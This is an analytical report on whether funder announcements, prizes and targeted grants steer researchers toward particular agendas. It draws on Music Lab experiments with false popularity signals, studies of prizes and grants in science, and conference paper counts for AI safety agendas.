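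Suppose the funder backs the agenda with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In the example of control and scalable oversight, the honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 for control and about 0.19 for scalable oversight. Randomising alone does not remove the incentive to misreport. Without weights, the honest forecaster's average loss is about 0.24, while a forecaster who puts control at 20% has an average loss of only about 0.20, because the funder then usually backs scalable oversight.

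The funder now weights the loss, multiplying it by about 1.1 when it makes the likely choice and by 10 when it makes the unlikely one. These weights exactly cancel the probabilities of the two choices, so the expected loss is the sum of the losses for the two agendas, whichever one the funder favors. An honest forecaster's expected loss is now about 0.44. Forecasting 20% for control raises this to about 0.53, because the false forecast adds 0.09 to the expected loss for control and shifting the money no longer reduces the loss. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, the forecaster's expected payoff is the same as if they took part in a separate market for each option.

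A lottery would also help with the problem of the funder's private knowledge. If the probabilities depend only on the published forecasts, the funder's opinion of an agenda can't affect whether it gets the money. Comparing the winning and losing agendas, using the same weights, would then show the effect of the money.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the lottery sometimes requires the funder to back an option it expects to be worse. Reducing the chance of this from 10% to 1% raises the weight on that choice from 10 to 100, so one unlucky result could outweigh years of good forecasts. Boeken and colleagues note that the funder must also know the probabilities it used or estimate them without bias, and that it is unclear whether an unbiased estimator exists. A committee that decides by debate has no such probabilities. The lottery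 also doesn't stop students from reading the forecast and joining the agenda that lost.

*Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers asking a single expert to recommend an action instead of forecasting the outcome of each one. For a broad class of preferences, the decision maker can give the expert an incentive to recommend the action the decision maker would most prefer. This may be enough for a funder who only wants good advice, but a recommendation contains no probabilities to check later against an agenda's growth.

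*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes forecasting a proxy that people can observe for every option, whichever one the decision maker picks. For research agendas, the proxy might be the rating that an independent panel will give each proposal next year. The funder could then score every forecast and always back the agenda it thinks best. But the forecasts would be only as useful as the ratings, and the panel would have to rate the proposals without being influenced by which agenda was funded.

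## Controlled experiments: what false signals of success do

Experimenters can separate the effect of apparent success from the effect of merit by making arbitrarily chosen items look more successful than they are and comparing them with similar items left alone. Any extra success must then come from the false appearance. The main experiments of this kind used songs, online comments, petitions and fundraising campaigns, so applying their results to research agendas needs some justification.

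### Turning the charts upside down

The best-known experiments took place in the Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting from zero.

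Different songs became hits in different worlds, although each world offered the same songs to similar people. Showing the counts also widened the gap between hits and failures. The measure of a song's quality was its popularity among visitors who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The counts in that experiment were true, but two of its designers, Salganik and Watts, tested false ones in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They recruited 12,207 participants and let them build up true download counts for the 48 songs. They then inverted the counts once, so that the most popular song, with 128 downloads, swapped counts with the least popular, which had 9, the second swapped with the 47th, and so on. After that, each real download again added one to a song's count. Two worlds continued from the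 inverted counts and one from the true counts, while a separate group saw no counts.

The false ranks were self-fulfilling for most songs, which moved towards the positions the inversion had given them. But the best song was on course to regain first place, while the second-best was heading for about 20th. These final ranks are extrapolations, because the experiment ended before the order had settled.

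A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The inversion set the correlation between the songs' new order and their earlier one to −1. It then rose to about 0, so the false order did not last, but the earlier order did not return either. The inversion also made popularity a much poorer guide to what people liked. The correlation between a song's popularity and its appeal, as measured without counts, was 0.40 in one inverted world and 0.45 in the other, against 0.82 in the unchanged world. Squaring these figures shows that appeal can account for 16% to 20% of the variation in popularity after the inversion, against 67% without it.

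Total downloads also fell, from 2,898 in the unchanged world to about 2,200 in the inverted ones. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, takes this as a sign that visitors sensed something wrong with the rankings. A simpler explanation is that the false counts led people to listen to worse songs, which they downloaded less often.

That explanation fits a reanalysis of the 2006 data. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) splits each visit into two steps, choosing a song to hear and deciding whether to download it. It concludes that other people's choices affected which songs visitors heard, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Much of the evidence is indirect, since it comes from a model that assumes this and closely reproduces the size of the hits and the differences between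 worlds.

Krumme and colleagues also found that a song's position on the screen mattered. The inversion moved the best song to the bottom of a list that visitors had to scroll through, so it changed what people noticed as well as what they believed to be popular. Later experiments tried to separate these two effects. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports that one experiment found position had twice the effect of social influence, and that another, in a supervised computer laboratory, found no evidence of social influence.

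### Whether the crowd corrects itself

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks people have read too much into these results. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he accepts that people follow the crowd, but asks whether they follow it closely enough to keep a bad choice in the lead. If 90% of earlier people chose the worse of two options, it can keep that share only if at least 90% of the next people also choose it. This is the fixed-point condition again, with popularity in place of the forecast.

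In his example, 15% of people would choose option A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but by accident 95% of the early choosers picked it. Suppose later people go halfway between their own preferences and what they see. The next group then chooses A 55% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall popularity falls to 75%, so the group after that chooses it 45% of the time. A's popularity stops changing only at 15%, where it would have been without the accident.

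Van de Rijt reanalysed the inverted Music Lab worlds by comparing the songs that had swapped download counts. In 20 of the 24 pairs the inversion had favoured the worse song, and in all 20 the better song gained on it afterwards. Among the second half of visitors, the best song got more downloads than the worst in both worlds, 75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other.

This is compatible with the second-best song falling to about 20th, because each pair compares a good song with a correspondingly bad one. A song can overtake the 47th-best and still rank behind many mediocre ones. In both analyses, the very best items tend to recover. The analyses differ on how far the rest would have recovered if the experiment had continued, which its data can't determine.

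Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment with 5,068 paid online participants. They answered seven questions, each a choice between two options, such as two pieces of music, two candidates for president or two environmental measures. He chose pairs that were hard to decide between. When participants saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He showed other participants counts that began with a false lead of about 93% for that option and then included real choices.

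The first 100 people to see the false counts chose the worse option about half the time. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and later participants consistently preferred the better one. In all seven cases the false lead disappeared.

He also tried a version in which popularity determined what people could choose. Each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the newcomer had to take it.

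| Question | Chose the worse option, no counts | False counts | False counts, and popularity limits the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Elections | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Environmental measures | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

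In the last column, the worse option locked in for the two questions where it passed 50%. A short calculation shows why 50% is the threshold. If the worse option has a share s of past choices, a newcomer sees only that option with probability s² and has to take it. The newcomer sees both options with probability 2s(1 − s). If a fraction c of the people who see both pick the worse one, the newcomer ends up with it with probability s² + 2cs(1 − s), which exceeds s exactly when c is above one half. Limited options therefore preserve a mistake only if most people who see both options choose the worse one, and the false counts seem to have been enough to make them do so for these two questions.

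Even when options end up in the right order, their relative sizes can be wrong. Krumme and colleagues simulated a longer Music Lab experiment, with 100,000 listens in each world instead of 2,500. With visible counts, their measure of how much market shares differ between worlds fell only from about 0.012 to 0.008. Without them, it fell to about a hundredth of its earlier value. Van de Rijt accepts that popularity can exaggerate differences in quality even when it ranks the options correctly. An agenda that deserves to be slightly larger than another could therefore end up several times larger.

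### False votes and gifts at random

A false signal as small as one vote can also affect later ratings. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site to receive a false up-vote, a false down-vote or nothing. A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average.

False down-votes had no such lasting effect. Some readers joined in with the negative vote while others corrected it, and over time the two responses cancelled out (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Readers followed false up-votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on topics such as economics and IT (MIT News, *how online ratings affect your judgment*). That may be mildly reassuring about technical fields, although voting on a comment about IT requires no technical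 judgement.

The correction of negative votes may be specific to that site. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. A false up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average, while a false down-vote lowered it by 5% for posts and 37% for comments. A few very popular items dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The effect of a false down-vote may persist on Reddit because the site ranks items by score. A down-vote makes an item harder to find, and readers who never see a comment can't correct its score.

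In the experiment closest to research funding, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (*Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, 2014) picked 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no donations yet, and gave a small sum to a random half. Of the projects that received the gift, 70% attracted at least one other donor, against 39% of the rest. They received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the rest. The researchers also gave favourable ratings to randomly chosen product reviews and awards to randomly chosen productive Wikipedia editors, and both groups later received more recognition from other people.

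Larger gifts added little. In a further test the researchers gave some projects nothing, some 1% of their target from a single donor, and some 4% from four donors. Later donors supported 32% of the projects given nothing, 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. Only the difference between none and one was statistically significant, not the difference between one and four. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, notes that these effects appeared on sites meant to reward quality by pooling many people's judgements.

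A first donation made a project seem worth looking at, and perhaps worth a few dollars, but van de Rijt reported in 2019 that these gifts did not noticeably change how many projects reached their funding target. By analogy, a foundation's first grant to an obscure agenda should draw more followers than its fifth, but this early interest may not be enough to sustain the agenda.

The response can also be tiny. In the 2014 study, adding 12 signatures to each of 100 online petitions had no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the test with 400 petitions they created about economic inequality, each starting with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. When they excluded people who signed several petitions, the average number of new signatures per petition rose with the starting number, from 0.47 to 0.81. Larger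 gifts did have larger effects here, but each additional new signature took about 150 extra initial ones.

### From songs to research agendas

Academics respond to publicity as well. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* reports this result from a field experiment that used Twitter to promote papers by economists looking for their first jobs. That experiment concerns hiring, so to test the effect of an announced priority directly, a funder would have to choose some of its priorities by lottery and observe what researchers did.

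Without such a test, the Music Lab's result about the best songs should be applied to research agendas with caution. "Best" meant most popular among people who saw no counts, and van de Rijt used the same definition. A crowd that corrects itself returns to what its members would have chosen independently, which is a reasonable measure of quality for songs. But an agenda's promise depends on whether it would make AI safer, and researchers choosing independently could all be wrong about that. They might share a preference for problems that produce quick papers, for instance. The effect of a false signal could then wear off completely, and the most promising agenda could still be small.

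A researcher who switches agendas also gives up hard-won skills and contacts, while someone who downloads a free song gives up far less, so a false signal should have less effect on the choice of agenda. Acerbi suggests, as a possibility to test, that celebrities may sway people's choice of coffee brand but have less influence when the choice is costly. Announcements should therefore have the most influence on newcomers, who have no earlier agenda to abandon. The prospect of losing skills and contacts also slows correction, because people who joined on a false signal will hesitate to leave.

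Slow feedback probably strengthens the effect of false signals. Music Lab visitors could judge a song within minutes and then rely on their own judgement. Researchers can't yet judge a method meant for more capable AI systems that way, so they have more reason to rely on other people's opinions. In an earlier laboratory experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each saw one ball drawn from it and all the previous guesses. When about 90% of those guesses were wrong, 77% of the next ones were wrong too. In van de Rijt's own experiment, only about half of the first 100 people followed a false lead of 93%. Even in the urn experiment, the majority for the wrong answer was slowly shrinking.

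The small number of agendas should weaken the effect somewhat. People could not sample all 48 songs, so they used the counts to choose which ones to play, whereas a researcher can at least read a summary of each major agenda. But newcomers still depend on mentors to offer projects they can join, much like the participants who could choose only what their predecessors had chosen. Search tools can have a similar effect. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) argues that services such as Google Scholar shape the content of research as well as helping people find it.

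Researchers also make their choices in front of colleagues who may later review their papers or hire them, whereas Music Lab visitors were anonymous. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines aloud after hearing several others give the same obviously wrong answer, and they repeated it 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, this fell to 9%. Choosing in public therefore probably strengthens a false signal when everyone influential agrees, but a single respected funder or lab that openly backs something else could undo much of the effect.

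The number of people choosing also matters. In van de Rijt's experiment, the false counts clearly influenced the first 200 participants, but the better options pulled ahead among the thousands who followed. If only a hundred people a year choose between two agendas, a false lead could affect their choices for several years, and the funder might make another announcement in that time.

All of these considerations probably matter less than researchers' need for others to work on the same agenda. Researchers gain from joining an agenda that others join, whereas a song sounds the same however many people download it. Van de Rijt excluded cases like the researchers' from his argument. He says a crowd can lock in on a worse option under conditions such as bank runs, high-stakes coordination and technologies that improve as more people adopt them, because anyone who leaves the majority is then worse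 off. A false announcement about an agenda can therefore become a good reason to join it, even for someone who knows it was false.

Crowdfunding donors face a mild version of this problem, since a project needs enough of them to reach its target. *Highly Successful Projects Inhibit Coordination on Crowdfunding Sites* (Solomon, Ma and Wash, 2016) found in a laboratory simulation that one hugely successful project made the others less likely to get funded, even when it could not take any of their donations. Solomon and colleagues argue that the successful project set too high a standard for what a fundable project looks like, so donors underestimated how many people would support the rest. A heavily promoted agenda might similarly lead researchers to give up on a smaller one that had enough potential members to survive.

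Researchers who do join a popular agenda may also explore less. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,008 people each picked images from growing collections and altered them, much as researchers build on earlier papers. In half of the 128 collections, participants could see how often others had built on each image, and this information held back innovation.

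## Evidence from science at large: what prizes and targeted grants do to research topics

Funders rarely choose their priorities at random. Researchers therefore have to estimate the effect of a prize or a call for proposals by comparing the research topic with a similar one that had neither. Economists often combine this matched comparison with difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two topics changed instead of how large they became.

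Suppose one of two similar topics wins a prize:

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic that won | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| Topic that did not | 80 | 130 | +50 |

Annual output rose by 80 papers in the winning topic and by 50 in the other topic, which had no prize, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the prize's effect is 30 extra papers a year. This estimate is correct if both topics would have gained the same number of papers had neither won, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers judge how plausible the assumption is by checking whether the two topics grew by similar amounts before the prize.

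The estimated effect of the prize also depends on whether one counts growth in papers or in percentages. The topic without a prize grew by 62.5%. At that rate, the winning topic would have reached about 162 papers without the prize, so the prize would account for only about 18. The two methods would give the same result if both topics had started at 100 papers, so it helps to match topics on size as well as on growth.

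### What follows a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, applied this method to 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, and found suitable matches for 11,539 of these topics in 19 disciplines.

Each prizewinning topic was matched with five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize. The matching used six yearly measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, the number of scientists continuing to work on it, the number publishing on it for the first time, and the number of "stars" (scientists among the 5% most cited in the discipline). The two groups had to be statistically indistinguishable on all six measures in the prize year and in each of the ten years before it.

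The prizewinning topics and their matches diverged from the first year after the prize. Ten years on, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers a year than their matches, 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants and 47% more star scientists, and they kept 55% more of their existing scientists. The gaps were still widening after year five, when they ranged from 17% to 30%, depending on the measure.

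The study's regression figures, converted from logarithms, imply that prizewinning topics averaged about 128% more papers a year in the decade after the prize than in the decade before. The matched topics, which won no prize, averaged about 84% more. A simple before-and-after chart of the prizewinning topics would therefore have greatly overstated the prize's effect, since output in the matched topics rose about two-thirds as much without one.

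The prizewinners probably contributed little to the extra growth. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) found that winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine became much less productive after the award. If other prizes have a similar effect, the additional papers must come from other people.

Money doesn't seem to explain the gap either, at least in medicine. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 prizewinning topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. These topics had no more NIH funding than their matches before the prize, and their number of grants stayed about the same afterwards, yet they still grew more than their matches. The result held when all the matched topics also had NIH funding. The data cover only one funder, so charities, companies or other governments may still have responded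 to the prizes.

### Whether the juries saw the growth coming

Jin and colleagues call the link between prizes and topic growth non-causal, and say that a firm conclusion may require natural experiments. The obvious alternative explanation is that prize juries are good at recognising topics that are about to grow rapidly.

Matching rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that juries just reward topics that are already growing quickly. But jury members read papers and hear conference talks, so they may know that a new technique has made a topic much easier to study a year or two before this affects any of the six measures. They could then honour the topic while other specialists were already planning to enter it, and it would grow with or without the prize.

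Matching can also create some of the gap. Suppose prizewinning topics tend to be strong ones that would keep growing, while some matched topics are weaker and had an unusually lucky decade. The two groups look the same up to the prize year because the researchers chose them to match. Afterwards the lucky topics return to their usual growth, and the prizewinning ones appear to accelerate by comparison. Requiring a match on six measures over ten years reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

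The earliest part of the gap probably reflects work already under way or relabelling. Relabelling is possible because the study's database assigns papers to topics by their text, but it can't easily explain a gap that widens for ten years. That looks more like recruitment of researchers, though it would also fit a topic whose real promise was becoming clear.

The prizes' characteristics help a little in judging whether prizes cause growth or anticipate it. Growth was larger after prizes for recent work, prizes specific to one discipline and prizes that came with money. In *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*, Uzzi told Physics World that a prize for recent research gives people a sense that a boom is coming. This is plausible, but a jury that honours recent work is also best placed to foresee a boom.

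Prize money gives clearer evidence of whether prizes cause growth or juries foresee it, since paying the winner shouldn't improve a jury's foresight. Money makes a prize more conspicuous, so if prizes cause growth, those with money should cause more of it. Prizes with money were followed by more growth, but after Jin and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the gap in citation growth was only 1.9% larger for these prizes.

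An individual prize is also a weak predictor of a topic's growth. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The averages therefore describe a tendency across thousands of topics, and many prizewinning topics did not grow unusually fast.

Foresight and the imperfect matching probably make the 40% figure overstate a prize's effect. The loose link between prizes and topics biases the figure downward. There are about four topics per award, and if only the one the jury meant to honour responds, averaging over all four understates its response. A prize probably does cause some growth, but these data can't establish how much.

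### Paying scientists to change topic

Targeted grants are closer than prizes are to what an AI safety funder does when it announces a priority. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls in which the NIH set aside money for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each call typically offered $2–3 million in total.

Winners and losers of a grant competition usually differ in quality, so Myers relied on differences in funding chances that came from the NIH's budget rules rather than from the proposals. The NIH organises its review panels by scientific field, but proposals compete for money within institutes that mostly cover particular diseases. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute has more money left that year. Myers used nearly 5,000 applications to targeted calls and about 29,500 to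 the NIH's open competitions, where scientists propose their own topics.

Winners of targeted grants published more than comparable unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Myers reports in a London School of Economics blog post that both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a typical grant.

Myers also estimated what it would cost to make scientists change direction. For each scientist and call, he measured how similar the scientist's earlier papers were to the call's aims and recorded whether the scientist applied. Scientists applied more often when a call offered more money, and less often when it was further from their own work. He used the ratio of these two effects to calculate how much extra money would make up for a given distance. He estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work would take roughly $4 million,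 much more than any of the NIH's common grants.

Neither the abstract nor the online appendix of the published paper gives that dollar figure. In the appendix, Myers says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of the 2018 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted under the paper's title, says the same change takes an extra $1 million a year. Grants in his data averaged about $400,000 in their first year and $1.9 million in all, which suggests they ran for about five years. An extra $1 million a year over that period would be about $5 million, so the two estimates are at least of similar size.

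One standard deviation is a small move that most outsiders would hardly call a change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The fourfold increase would be enough to get this scientist to work next on a DNA vaccine for an immunodeficiency virus in the same species, instead of on a dengue vaccine.

A funder may have to pay less than these estimates when it names a topic that researchers already find exciting. NIH staff told Myers that they use such calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have avoided some of these areas for good reasons.

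Myers notes that changes of 30% in research direction are common in his data. Scientists often move that far for reasons of their own, such as a new result or a new collaborator, even though it is expensive to make them do so with a grant.

### When losing applicants move too

Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants measures the effect of getting the money but not the effect of announcing the call, because both groups read the announcement and wrote proposals in response.

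Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, added a comparison group of scientists who could have applied but did not. They studied targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and measured how closely each scientist's publications from the five years before and after a call resembled its text. They matched applicants with non-applicants in the same fields, partly on how similar their work already was to the call.

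Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but funded and rejected applicants moved by similar amounts. An earlier version of the paper, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), gives the effect sizes and covers 21 calls, 1,234 applications and 152 winners. Compared with similar non-applicants, rejected applicants moved 11.6% of a standard deviation closer to the call. If similarity follows a bell curve, that would take a scientist from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. The estimated difference between winners and rejected applicants was close to zero, but with so few winners the study could have missed a small effect of the money.

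This is the best evidence so far that a call can change people's research before any money arrives. Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives people new ideas and contacts, and that unsuccessful applicants may find other funding or carry out a reduced version of the project. But the applicants may already have been planning to move toward the topic. They weren't moving toward it faster than non-applicants before the call, but the data wouldn't show plans that hadn't yet led to papers. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that they haven't definitively separated the call's effect from this kind of selection.

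The Swedish results for rejected applicants also seem to conflict with Myers's finding that winners moved more than losers. The calls may explain the difference, since the NIH's were usually narrow and the Swedish foundation's often spanned several disciplines. A rejected applicant can more easily continue with a broad topic under another grant.

Other studies compare targeted grants with open ones, and they disagree about whether targeting has any additional effect. Madsen and Nielsen's *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (2024) paired 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Recipients whose funder chose the theme changed their research more than those who proposed their own aims, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests after their grants ended.

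In Norway and Switzerland, the Research on Research Institute found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes in recipients' research than open grants did. Its *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports that publications acknowledging a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but that the recipients' other work changed much less. A funder that counted only those publications would therefore overestimate how much it had changed the recipients' research.

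Early results from the same project had looked more favourable to targeting. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, Brady, Traag and colleagues reported that targeted funding aligned closely with what researchers published. But the two can align without researchers changing topic, because a call on a topic mostly attracts people who already work on it.

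### Paying for newcomers

Grants change the direction of research more when they are meant to bring in researchers new to a field. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who received US clean-energy grants with matched scientists who did not. The funded scientists' work moved closer to the topic of their grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a government agency that seeks out researchers new to clean energy, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls.

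These newcomers had careers in other fields. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) counted doctoral dissertations on energy technologies to find out whether funding also attracts people who are still training. Each year the US Department of Energy (DOE) requests an amount for each technology, and Congress usually grants a different one. In the 2011 budget, for example, Congress funded a fossil-fuel programme that the department had not proposed.

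Dugoua and colleagues predicted the size of each grant from the department's request and from which party held the White House and each chamber of Congress, then used the difference between the actual and predicted amounts. These differences may come from a committee member's local interests or from bargaining over other parts of the budget. They can't reflect foresight about research as long as Congress doesn't know more than the department about which technologies are promising. This makes the design stronger than a comparison of prizewinning topics.

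Their preliminary estimate is that 10% more accumulated funding leads to 2–4% more dissertations, at $3–6 million for each additional one. Attracting newcomers through a general research budget is therefore expensive. Each additional dissertation costs about as much as the 30% change in one established scientist's work that Myers reports, although in both cases the money also pays for research.

Paying for training places directly seems more efficient. In *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that each additional government-funded doctoral student leads to roughly one more doctorate. The figure would have been much lower if government money had mostly replaced support the same students would have received elsewhere.

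Early funding can also affect who remains in research. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off for grants to young Dutch researchers, whose review scores were almost the same. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding. By 2018 they were also 50% more likely to be professors, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018).

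That result concerns careers rather than topics and applies to people near the cut-off of one programme, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But if a funder prefers one topic when choosing among equally good young applicants, the same process could fill senior posts with people who work on that topic. A study that followed each grant for only five years would miss most of this effect.

Even ordinary research money can take years to produce papers. *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending* (Popp, 2015) found that an extra $1 million for energy research led to one or two more publications, with delays of up to ten years.

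Sudden funding cuts could test the same effects in reverse, but they are hard to study by counting words. *Science under threat* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026, and that US agencies had begun enforcing lists of forbidden words that included "climate change". Researchers can drop a forbidden phrase and continue the project, so a text search would show a decline in a topic that people were still studying.

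### Why recognition and money appear to differ

Prizewinning topics grow faster than similar topics for ten years, even where NIH funding is flat, while a grant of a few million dollars shifts an established scientist's research topics slightly and for a few years. Because the studies measure different things, this contrast is only weak evidence that praise works better than money.

A topic can grow substantially even if almost every existing scientist keeps working on the same things as before. In Myers's data, only about one in 1,800 of the scientists who could have applied to a given NIH call did so, but with roughly 140,000 potential applicants, that is still about 77 people per call. If 77 people took up a topic that previously had 100, it would grow by 77%.

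New scientists also account for much of the growth after a prize. About 46% of the entrants that Jin and colleagues counted were publishing their first paper. Myers's estimate of the cost of changing direction doesn't apply to these new scientists.

Recruitment of beginners can't be the whole explanation, because the prizewinning topics also attracted more star scientists. But Jin and colleagues count a scientist as working on a topic after a single paper. Suppose a famous chemist writes one paper on a prizewinning subject with a new student while the rest of the laboratory carries on as before. The chemist would count as an arrival, but Myers's measure would show only a small change in the chemist's work.

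The studies of prizes and targeted grants also cover different kinds of topic. Juries honour work that specialists admire, so some of the growth after a prize would have happened anyway. The NIH often directs its calls at areas that scientists have neglected, so its grants have to attract them to topics they tend not to choose. If the NIH had instead announced grants for recent prizewinning topics, grants might have looked more effective and prizes less so.

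Finally, a grant ends on a fixed date, and the recipient then has to find other support, often for the work they did before the grant. Nobody withdraws a prize, and if it draws enough people into a topic, the benefits of coordination can keep them there even after they have forgotten the prize. This could explain why the gap kept widening, although no study here tests it directly.

### What carries over to AI safety

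AI safety is a young field with many newcomers, so evidence about doctoral students and new entrants is probably a better guide than evidence about established biomedical scientists. Much of the difficulty of moving a biomedical laboratory to a new topic comes from specialised knowledge and from equipment that can cost more than $100,000 an item. A machine-learning researcher who moves from evaluations to control can keep most of their programming skills and often the same models. Announced priorities should therefore affect AI safety agendas more than Myers's figures suggest, and mentoring places may have more effect than research grants of the same total value.

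AI safety has few large funders, which should strengthen the effect further. A scientist who disliked an NIH call could apply to the agency's much larger open competitions instead, but if a dominant AI safety funder loses interest in an agenda, the researchers working on it may have few other places to apply. The effect also might not fade after five years if the same funder keeps renewing its priority, although the researchers it supports could then be more exposed when it changes its mind.

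These same features make the effect harder to measure. Jin and colleagues had thousands of topics with ten years of history, while AI safety has a few dozen agendas, some only a year or two old. An announcement by a major funder also reaches everyone in the field at once, so there may be no unaffected agenda for comparison.

Difference-in-differences can also overstate an announcement's effect when agendas compete for the same people. Suppose interpretability and control each have 100 researchers, and an announcement persuades ten of them to leave control for interpretability. Interpretability now has 110 and control has 90. The estimated effect is 20 additional researchers, but interpretability gained only ten and the field as a whole gained none.

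## Counts of money, papers and people in AI safety agendas

If money or endorsement makes agendas grow, it should come before the growth, and much of the growth should have some connection to it. Several people have counted the field's papers, grants and staff, so both points can be checked, at least roughly. This is a weaker test than a comparison with unaffected agendas, which isn't available.

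### Papers at the main conferences

The most useful count covers the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, separating work on the safety of advanced AI from work on other topics, such as fairness or the reliability of narrower systems. It labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

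| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers at the conferences rose 111-fold. The total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold, so safety's share rose 25-fold. That share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled.

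*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found almost the same trend at ten conferences, including some on language and on AI ethics. The share there rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with a similar jump between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two counts include many of the same papers and both used language models from the DeepSeek family. Silva repeated the classification on a sample with an unrelated model. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper, and much of that 85% agreement would be expected by chance.

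*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition that includes nearly everything people associate with AI safety and security. It counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and puts growth over the period at 312%, compared with more than 1,000% for safety papers at the three conferences in the four years to 2023.

Counts can also change between editions. The 2018–2023 figures imply about 13,500 articles with American authors, but ETO's *AI Safety*, which covers 2019–2024, lists only 11,829. It also shows American output growing by 66%, so moving the period forward a year should have raised the total. ETO presumably changed its data or its classifier.

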